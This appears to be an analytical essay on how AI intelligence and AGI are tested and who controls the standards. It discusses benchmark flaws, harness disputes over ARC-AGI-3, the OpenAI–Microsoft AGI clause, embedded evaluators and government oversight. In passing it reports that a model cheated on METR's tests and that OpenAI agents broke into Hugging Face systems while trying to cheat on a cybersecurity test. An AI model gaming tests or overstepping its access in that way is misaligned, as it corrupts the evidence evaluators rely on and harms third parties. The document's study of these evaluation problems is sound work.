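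Maudlin's other point is harder to answer. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. But a glance isn't enough if the shopper knows that many people have worked hard to make imitation apples and that the shop might stock them. Similarly, an examiner who knows that engineers built a system and trained it on human text has a reason to demand more evidence from it than from a person. Maudlin calls this using all the available evidence and denies that it is bias.

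This justifies examining machines more closely, but it does not determine the result. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, goes further and claims that the known mechanism of language models, statistical prediction of text, sufficiently explains what they do. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that the mechanism could not fully explain. But knowing that developers trained a model to predict text does not reveal which methods the model learned, and Bergen says that researchers lack a detailed account of how its abilities emerged. If Vannacci's requirement applied to people, a complete explanation of the brain would, oddly, count against human intelligence. Vannacci avoids this by exempting people because the concept of intelligence comes from them.

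### Two ways to underrate a machine

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe two more specific errors. Both depend on the distinction between performance (how well a system does on a task) and competence (its underlying capacity to do the task under ideal conditions). For example, a student who lacks competence may perform well by cheating, and nerves may make a competent student perform badly.

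Auxiliary oversight is the error of assuming that a model's failure always shows a lack of competence, when something unrelated to the ability under test may have caused it. One example involves sentences with nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man beside the doors holds are old", where the solver has to match "are" with "keys" and ignore the nouns in between. An early study found that people did better than language models on difficult sentences of this kind. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no introduction to the task. The researcher Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples added to the models' prompts. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than those the people had faced.

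The experiment is convincing because it changed the suspected cause and the failure disappeared. Without such a check, a defender could blame any failure on an auxiliary factor.

Mechanistic chauvinism is the error of assuming that a model lacks real competence because it solves a problem differently from a person. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate it with addition. A model that had memorised a large list of sums would not be competent, because it could not handle new numbers, but one that had learned a general method would be, even if no person used that method.

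Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program mislabels it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes 2019 experiments in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see. The mistakes therefore came from an unfamiliar method of recognising objects, although critics had taken them as proof that the programs had learned nothing meaningful. The programs still made errors that a person would not make, which matters to anyone who relies on them in place of a person.

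Millière and Rathkopf disagree with Maudlin about what an intelligent system's inner workings have to be like. Maudlin attributes intelligence to a system when it does something appropriately similar to what people do, while Millière and Rathkopf ask only that its method be general and robust. Their test is fairer to an unfamiliar system, but to apply it, examiners must either look inside the model or vary the problems enough to show that the method is general.

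It also matters whether examiners are testing for human-level or human-like intelligence. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines human-level as matching people's accuracy, and human-like as also sharing their patterns of error and doubt. A calculator that never makes a mistake is at least human-level at arithmetic, but not human-like. It is reasonable to require that a program that simulates voters resemble people, but a program that proves theorems doesn't need to.

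Some supposedly human standards do not reflect how people answer. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on topics such as irony, morality and social situations. The participants' judgements agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average. On one task, which asked whether remarks were supportive, agreement was 45%, slightly worse than guessing, so a model that gave typical human answers would have failed it.

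### Methods from research on babies and animals

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell proposes that AI researchers adopt the methods psychologists use with subjects who cannot explain themselves. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her lecture at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, she advises researchers to watch for their own anthropomorphic bias and to design controls that could disprove a favourite explanation. She also recommends varying the test items, investigating how the subject produces its answers, separating competence from performance, and studying errors as carefully as successes.

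One of her cases is a 2007 experiment on whether babies prefer helpful individuals. Babies watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try and fail to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed the circle up, and in another a square pushed it down. Given a choice between the triangle and the square, almost all the babies reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that babies judge individuals by how they treat others.

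In 2012 another group noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top of the hill, which happened only in the helping scene, so the babies might simply have liked the bouncing. The group ran three versions, with the bounce in the helping scene, the hindering scene or both. The babies tended to choose the character from the scene with the bounce, and they chose each character about equally often when both scenes had one. The original study's lead author replied in 2015 that the new scenes might have hidden what the circle was trying to do. In 2024, a repetition of the original study by 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

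A benchmark can have a feature, like the bounce, that leads to the right answer without the ability it is supposed to measure. Mitchell and Martha Lewis looked for this in letter puzzles after a 2023 study found that the language model GPT-3 did as well on them as people. In a typical puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to work out what pqrs changes to. Mitchell and Lewis rearranged the alphabet and gave the solver the new order. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models did much worse. Mitchell concludes that the models' ability to make analogies was less robust than people's.

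The 2023 researchers disagreed. Solving the altered puzzles requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool, so they argued that the models had failed at counting rather than at analogy. This reply guards against auxiliary oversight, and researchers can test it by giving a model a counting tool and repeating the puzzles. Mitchell's proposal would make such exchanges routine. It draws experimental controls from research on humans without requiring the machine to resemble a person.

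### The problem with a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with failures few people would share, sometimes within the same subject. They reject the common picture of AI progressing along one line, from narrow abilities to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by success in achieving goals across environments, but they deny that there is a single correct way to weigh those goals and environments.

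Some critics have three complaints about "human-level" as a standard. People change it when machines reach it. It is vague, because nobody has established how many strengths make up for a given weakness. It is also hard to justify, since apes presumably have general intelligence too, and nobody uses apes as the standard. People also have their own peculiar weaknesses, such as a small working memory and susceptibility to optical illusions.

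Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that an absurd mistake does not show that an AI system lacks general intelligence, just as falling for an optical illusion does not show that a person lacks it. They also conclude that we can't infer broad abilities from a system's high IQ score, because the link between IQ scores and other abilities in humans may not hold in machines.

Four months earlier, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) had proposed such a single score in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing more than a century of human test results to see which abilities vary together. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points, and 100% signifies AGI. The published scores are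 for OpenAI models from 2023 and 2025, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
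| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The separate scores are more informative than the totals because they show that neither model could retain new information, such as a user's grocery list, from one day to the next. Developers partly hid this weakness by letting models read very long texts at once. Hendrycks and colleagues compare an artificial mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its overall power.

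Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 would have scored 97% if only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted, and zero if, as the engine comparison suggests, the weakest ability determined the result. They warn that the total could mislead, and recommend reporting the full profile of abilities.

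Hendrycks and colleagues also had to choose which abilities to list. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version of the human theory contains 16 broad abilities, and they left out six that were physical or sensory, such as smell and touch. They say they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. They answer Story's complaint more openly than Chen and colleagues did, because the exclusion is part of their definition. But a list drawn from differences between people cannot include an ability that no person has, and a system gets no extra credit for far exceeding an educated adult. The score can show which human abilities a machine lacks, but it is poorly suited to measuring a strange intelligence.

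### Failing at easy questions

In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google published a benchmark of questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions of a task. In one prompt, the model must count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

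The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly in a single attempt. When a model had to succeed in every attempt in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Under this stricter rule, a model that gets 16 of the 544 prompts wrong, an error rate of about 3%, fails almost 12% of the families if each error falls in a different one. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text.

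How the researchers selected the questions limits what the results show about machines and people. They kept an original question only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple and relatable, and that failing it would be shocking. The benchmark therefore concentrates on known weaknesses of AI and cannot show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. A test for people made up of optical illusions would be similarly unrepresentative.

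The comparison is also uneven because Kelly and colleagues describe the tasks as ones that a majority of people can complete, while the strict score requires a model to succeed every time. People make careless mistakes too, so a fair comparison would give them the same repeated attempts and the same scoring rule. These problems don't undermine the benchmark's stated purpose of testing whether a model is reliable enough to use without constant checking. Someone who needs the mugs counted correctly every time will care about the failures regardless of how the researchers found the questions.

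The benchmark Humanity's Last Exam applied a similar filter to expert-level questions. University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains that the benchmark's designers rejected any question that leading models could already answer. Early scores were therefore very low, at 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 8% for its o1. The designers of both tests made them difficult for AI on purpose, so a low first score is a poor measure of the gap between AI and people.

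### When it is fair to change the standard

People who are impressed by AI often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by raising the standard whenever a machine meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives the example of chess, which lost importance in discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue's victory in 1997. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people downgrade such skills to mere mechanical abilities to preserve humanity's distinction.

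Controlling a standard includes being able to revise it, so a change is not in itself unfair. It is a correction if the examiners can identify a defect in the old standard that would matter no matter who had passed. Chess is a reasonable example. As Chollet argues, skill at chess is evidence of general intelligence in a person but not in a machine, and Deep Blue's success made this obvious.

An objection is also more credible if someone raised it before machines passed the test. Ying and colleagues note that the philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a system could produce human-like output without genuine cognitive processing. Sceptics who make this argument about language models are applying an old objection, but someone who used to accept the Turing test and rejects it now only because machines have passed is evading the result.

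Adding a new requirement that most people would fail is another sign of evasion. Chen and colleagues point out that if AGI means the general ability of an ordinary person, it is unfair to demand revolutionary discoveries. That demand would be appropriate in a test for superintelligence.

Standards can also become easier to meet. Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that some recent definitions of AGI have weakened the term while companies' commercial interest in it has grown. A developer who redefines AGI to fit its latest product changes the standard just as much as a sceptic who makes it harder to meet.

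*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) proposes that anyone who claims a system has or lacks AGI should take the threshold from a source they cannot revise, and disclose any choices that remain. The human-derived test of Hendrycks and colleagues only partly meets the first condition. They took its structure from an existing theory but chose for themselves how to adapt the tests to machines, weight the abilities and combine the scores. Examiners can make later changes easier to judge by publishing such choices before testing, and by re-scoring earlier systems and the human baseline whenever they revise a rule.

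By these criteria, Humanity's First Exam is a correction as long as people use it to add a measure of reliability to what they already know. It would become an evasion if someone cited a miscounted coffee mug to dismiss a model's correct proof of a difficult theorem.

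## Who sets the tests today, and who can change them?

Developers, benchmark makers, independent evaluators and governments each control only some of the standards for judging machine intelligence. For example, a benchmark maker can write the tasks and the scoring rule but can't run the test unless a developer supplies the model. The table shows who controlled what at the end of 2026.

| Group | What it controls | Who pays | What it needs from others |
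|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Their own definitions of AGI, the scores they choose to publish, and the settings their models run in | Customers and investors | Little, because they own the models |
| Benchmark makers, such as the ARC Prize Foundation | Tasks, human baseline, scoring rule and official harness | Often donors, who may include AI companies | Access to the models through the developers' systems |
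| Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Their own tests and findings | Sometimes their own funders, sometimes the developer | Access to unreleased models, records and staff, and sometimes permission to publish |
| Governments | Laws, investigations and any tests they run themselves | Taxpayers | A legal power to demand access, or the developer's consent |

Evaluators can depend heavily on the company they examine. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied access to the model and its raw chain of thought. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR still reported the cheating that had made its three scores for the model unreliable, but readers cannot know whether the approval process removed other findings.

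### The AGI clause

Between 2019 and 2026, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft made a lot of money depend on whether a system was judged to be AGI. The programmer Simon Willison traced the clause through the companies' public statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". Once AGI existed, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology.

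In OpenAI's charter, AGI means systems that act with a high degree of autonomy and do most work of economic value better than people can, a definition that was too vague for a contract. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete definition in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profit its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. That threshold measures business success at least as much as intelligence, because a very popular program could meet it without being very intelligent, and a far more intelligent one would not meet it if OpenAI gave it away.

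OpenAI originally had the sole right to declare AGI. In October 2025, it announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 in either case.

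The panel gave outsiders their first formal say, though a limited one. Under the published terms, it could reject a declaration by OpenAI but could not make one itself. The announcement did not name the panel's members or the test they would apply.

The arrangement changed again six months later. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. This is an inference, since the announcement doesn't mention AGI, but the clause seems to have no function left now that the payments and the licence have fixed dates.

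One benefit of removing the clause is that neither company now has a contractual reason to stretch the definition of AGI. Previously, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. But the expert panel was apparently dropped along with the clause, and OpenAI can still announce AGI whenever it likes.

### Social values in definitions of AGI

The charter's definition counts only economically valuable work, so it leaves out caring for a relative at home. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that every definition of AGI contains choices of this kind, and that they are unacknowledged in most of them. It describes intelligence as a "thick concept", which is what philosophers call a concept, like health, that both describes and evaluates. Anyone who defines such a concept has to decide which behaviour is desirable, and evidence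 alone cannot settle that.

Proposed tests of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ in what they require. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed that an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework, rejects definitions based only on economic value, but excludes physical tasks without explaining why. Steve Wozniak's coffee test, by contrast, requires a physical task, in which a machine must enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. Most tests examine one system working alone, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom would also compare machines with the combined abilities of a firm, a country or all of humanity.

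Legg and Hutter's formula also contains an unstated value judgment, because it measures how well an agent achieves its goals, whatever they are. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that intelligence could include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing and to object to bad ones. A developer who accepted that definition might build a system that sometimes refused its instructions, so the choice of definition would affect the product as well as its score. Measures become harder to change once institutions have organised money and work around them.

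Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose that the people AI will affect should help define the forms of machine intelligence worth building. They think it is not enough for experts to publish their own values. In their example, developed countries supplied 89% of the government reviews of a summary by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Even if its authors disclosed every choice, most people would lack the training to work out an alternative that reflected their own values. Elected representatives or a citizens' assembly, in which a selected group of ordinary people debates an issue, could make the decisions, so the proposal does not require a referendum on every question.

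An assembly faces considerable practical difficulties. Almost everyone has a stake in AI, so somebody must choose whom to invite. Organising one takes time, and leading benchmarks can become obsolete within a year. Developers could ignore its conclusions unless a law required otherwise. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that specialist knowledge is essential, and that definitions tied to a social context may make systems harder to compare.

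These objections are strongest for the technical parts of a standard. An assembly could not easily tell whether a hidden software test rejects correct programs, but it could reasonably discuss what AGI should mean in a law, or how reliable a medical system must be before a hospital uses it. Public participation therefore suits the definition and the pass mark better than the tasks and the scoring rule. The critique acknowledges that a definition is not wrong merely because it contains values.

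### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is the third version of the test series based on Chollet's definition of intelligence. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, tested about 500 members of the public on the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and a model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that baseline.

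ARC Prize's testing policy protects the foundation from the influence of its donors, who include AI companies. Donors get no special access to the hidden tasks and no say over methods or publication dates. Staff and board members with an interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it, and three academics review the general approach, but not each result. The foundation still needs the companies' cooperation. It has to send its "Semi-Private" tasks to their computers, relies on the companies' agreement not to keep the data, and admits that some tasks may leak over time.

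At first, the official leaderboard used one simple harness for every model. The Decoder reported that the foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build software around it. In tests with Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

OpenAI objected to the official harness in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises the record when it grows too long. On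 the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about one sixth as much text.

Noqta, a technology blog, reports that Chollet would prohibit harnesses made to solve the benchmark but allow general-purpose settings available to all customers. Five weeks after OpenAI's complaint, the foundation published results for GPT-6 Astra under both conditions. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for keeping reasoning and compacting the record. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons. Costs are rounded to the nearest $100.

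| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

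The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter scored 34 points higher than its best Standard score.

Each harness has a good argument in its favor. Human players remember what they were thinking a move ago, so deleting a model's reasoning takes away something they had. Its low score may then reflect an obstacle in the test, and overlooking such an obstacle is the error that Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary oversight. The Standard harness puts every company's model in the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The adapter also preserves a reasoning state that the foundation cannot read, so examiners can replay every move but cannot trace all the reasoning behind it.

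The foundation decides what its leaderboard shows, and has chosen to publish both results with labels. It treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies, but it cannot decide which number other people repeat. OpenAI advertised 99.9% on its launch page, and many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the second came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness alone, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

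The human comparison is also easy to misread. The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public ones. Both can be true because a game counts as solvable even if many people fail it or need more actions than the baseline. Astra may therefore have beaten an ordinary person on either harness, but this comparison relies on OpenAI's estimate, which covers a different set of games.

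When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it warned that a top score would not prove AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. It notes that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI systems can improve themselves. People therefore kept control of this standard even though a model had come close to the maximum score.

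ARC Prize may not apply its rules strictly. Its policy caps the cost of any run on the Semi-Private games at $10,000, but each of Astra's twelve results cost more than $17,000. Either the cap does not apply to ARC-AGI-3 or the foundation made an exception.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task is a problem that programmers have already fixed in a public project. The model receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and passes if its repair satisfies tests it cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI paid for a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified. Experts reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept 500. The industry adopted this version as a standard measure of progress.

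In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used a different name would fail.

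About 82 of the audited tasks were faulty, which is 16% of the full benchmark. If nobody could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, so models scoring 80.9% would have had almost no room left to improve.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers during training. It had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Rising scores could therefore reflect memory as well as skill.

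OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted the recommendation in July. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a human researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

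If that estimate is right, a model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score 70%. To reach 80.3%, it would also have to pass about a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete repairs pass, while others have tests that reject correct work. Because these faults can raise or lower a score, examiners cannot correct it simply by adding a few points. The engineers found tests that checked too little in 9.4% of the benchmark, but the agents found them in only 4.1%. The agents therefore missed more of the faults that can inflate a model's score, which matters for the use of AI judges.

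In both cases OpenAI was judging tests of its own products, but there are reasons to trust the findings. OpenAI published examples that other people can check, reported that its own models were among those that had seen the answers, and admitted its recommendation had been a mistake. Outside the company, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also rates that benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI still had a conflict of interest in choosing what to examine and when. It audited SWE-bench Verified after progress had slowed, and looked only at tasks that its model had trouble with. That method can find tests that reject good answers but will rarely find tests that accept bad ones. An independent auditor would also have checked a random sample of the tasks that models passed.

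OpenAI could not abolish either benchmark, and other companies may keep reporting the scores. But OpenAI uses results like these in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. By dropping a benchmark, it can change the evidence it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. It now favours tasks that experts write privately, which are less likely to enter training data but harder for outsiders to inspect than public ones.

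### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. This happened during development, so a test of the final model could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, which evaluators can't learn by testing the model alone. Apollo Research stands to gain because it does this kind of evaluation, but the example supports its argument.

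In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the findings, and METR may challenge a redaction publicly. METR's position is therefore much stronger than in June, when its whole report needed OpenAI's approval.

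Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* raises a different concern about the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic lists independence as a requirement and rules out evaluators who hold its shares, but a firm that owns no shares can still have a lot to lose.

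On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. He hopes OpenAI will treat this first phase as a step towards that level of access.

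Embedded evaluators help outsiders check how a company applies its standards much more than they help outsiders set or revise those standards. Reuters notes that both companies choose their own evaluators, and nothing in the published terms lets an evaluator change a threshold or stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims, such as a developer's claim that it monitors all internal use of a model, and report the results publicly. Apollo Research warns that the evaluations may achieve little if the findings don't influence the company's decisions.

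### What governments can require

Governments have run some AI tests. *The Automated Understudy* describes the speech-recognition contests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1987. For one contest, the institute kept a fixed set of recordings that competitors could use only once a year and then had to return. A neutral public body controlled the questions and the marking, and nobody could train on the test.

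The US currently relies mainly on companies' consent to oversee the most advanced models. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June 2026 under which the government would examine such models before release. On 29 September, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review the audits and enforce any repairs. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

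The accord now has deadlines. On 4 December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reported that the companies had promised to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and that they want the oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027. These dates will make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word. But the committee is part of the company's board, and the company hires the auditors, so the accord strengthens human control more than it strengthens control by outsiders.

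Two other federal efforts could go further. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents. This would give officials access without the companies' consent, but only to investigate possible violations of existing law. A new government task force also has 120 days to report on standards for advanced models, among other subjects. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force would also consider, under its proposed charter, whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, though it could only recommend such a requirement.

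An Illinois law requires companies to be audited starting in 2028. Unlike a pledge, the law still binds a company when complying becomes inconvenient. How much control it gives outsiders will depend on who selects the auditors and what the auditors may publish.

The European Union has the strongest of these powers on paper. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's information is not enough to show compliance, or when the Office needs to investigate serious risks across the Union. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, so the developer does not choose its examiner. The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can revise this threshold, but it measures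 only how much computation went into training, so the AI Office still needs tests, and people who can mark them, to judge how a model behaves.

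## What happens when AI outperforms the people who write and mark the tests?

Most tests of machine intelligence depend on people who can already do the tasks. They write the questions, work out the answers and supply the human results used to interpret AI scores. As AI systems overtake these people, examiners run short of hard questions, struggle to find mistakes in their own answer keys, and have no human results for the longest tasks. This is easiest to see in mathematics, where AI has improved very quickly and a computer can do part of the marking.

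### Running out of hard questions

FrontierMath is a group of mathematics benchmarks from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its main part contains several hundred unpublished problems in four tiers of difficulty. Epoch AI describes Tier 3 as suitable for an advanced graduate student and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics.

When FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Manifold's prediction market page, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, gives 6.25%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI rounds to 98% and calls saturation. The 2025 and 2026 scores are not exactly comparable, because Epoch AI issued a corrected set of problems in June 2026. Even a much better mathematician could score only 2.4 points more than Astra, so the benchmark can no longer measure progress beyond it.

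OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and its access to the problems is an obvious reason to be suspicious of its models' scores. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved eight problems at least once over two runs, including five that were held back. That is 25% of the held-back problems and 11% of those OpenAI had. The sample is small, but there is no sign that access helped. Access cannot explain much of Astra's score either, because Astra must have solved nearly all the held-back problems to score so high.

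The usual remedy for saturation is to write a harder benchmark. But examiners can't mark a conventional question until somebody has found the answer. A question-writer can sometimes start from the answer instead, for example by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors. Few subjects allow this. In the rest, a test with an answer key can be no harder than the problems its authors can solve.

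### Mistakes in the answer key

Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. Fewer than 42% of the recorded answers may have been wrong, since a correction can also change the wording of a problem. Scores rose after the correction while the order of the models stayed much the same, and Digital Applied infers that the errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong.

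Suppose a test has 100 questions and the answer key is wrong on five of them. A perfect solver scores 95, because the examiner marks five of its correct answers wrong, and a model can score higher only by matching some of the key's errors. Another model gets one of the 95 sound questions wrong but gives the key's wrong answer to three of the faulty ones, so it scores 97 and ranks above the perfect solver. It may have made the same mistakes as the question-writers, or seen the key during training.

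The same faults hardly affect low scores. A model that can solve 6% of both the faulty and the sound questions loses about 0.3 points to wrong answers in the key, while a model that can solve every question loses five points. Examiners could therefore tolerate a few errors when the best models scored 5%, but not once models approached full marks.

To find an error in an answer key, someone has to solve the problem better than its author did. A strong model can help by giving a different answer from the key, but the examiner then has to decide which is right. Agreement among several models is useful evidence, but models trained on similar material may share a mistake. Audits of the SWE-bench coding tests needed five or more engineers for each task, and research mathematics has far fewer qualified checkers than programming.

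### Tasks too long to time

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. It needs no human pass mark because task length is measured in human working time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon is not how long the model can keep running. A model might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a person ten hours.

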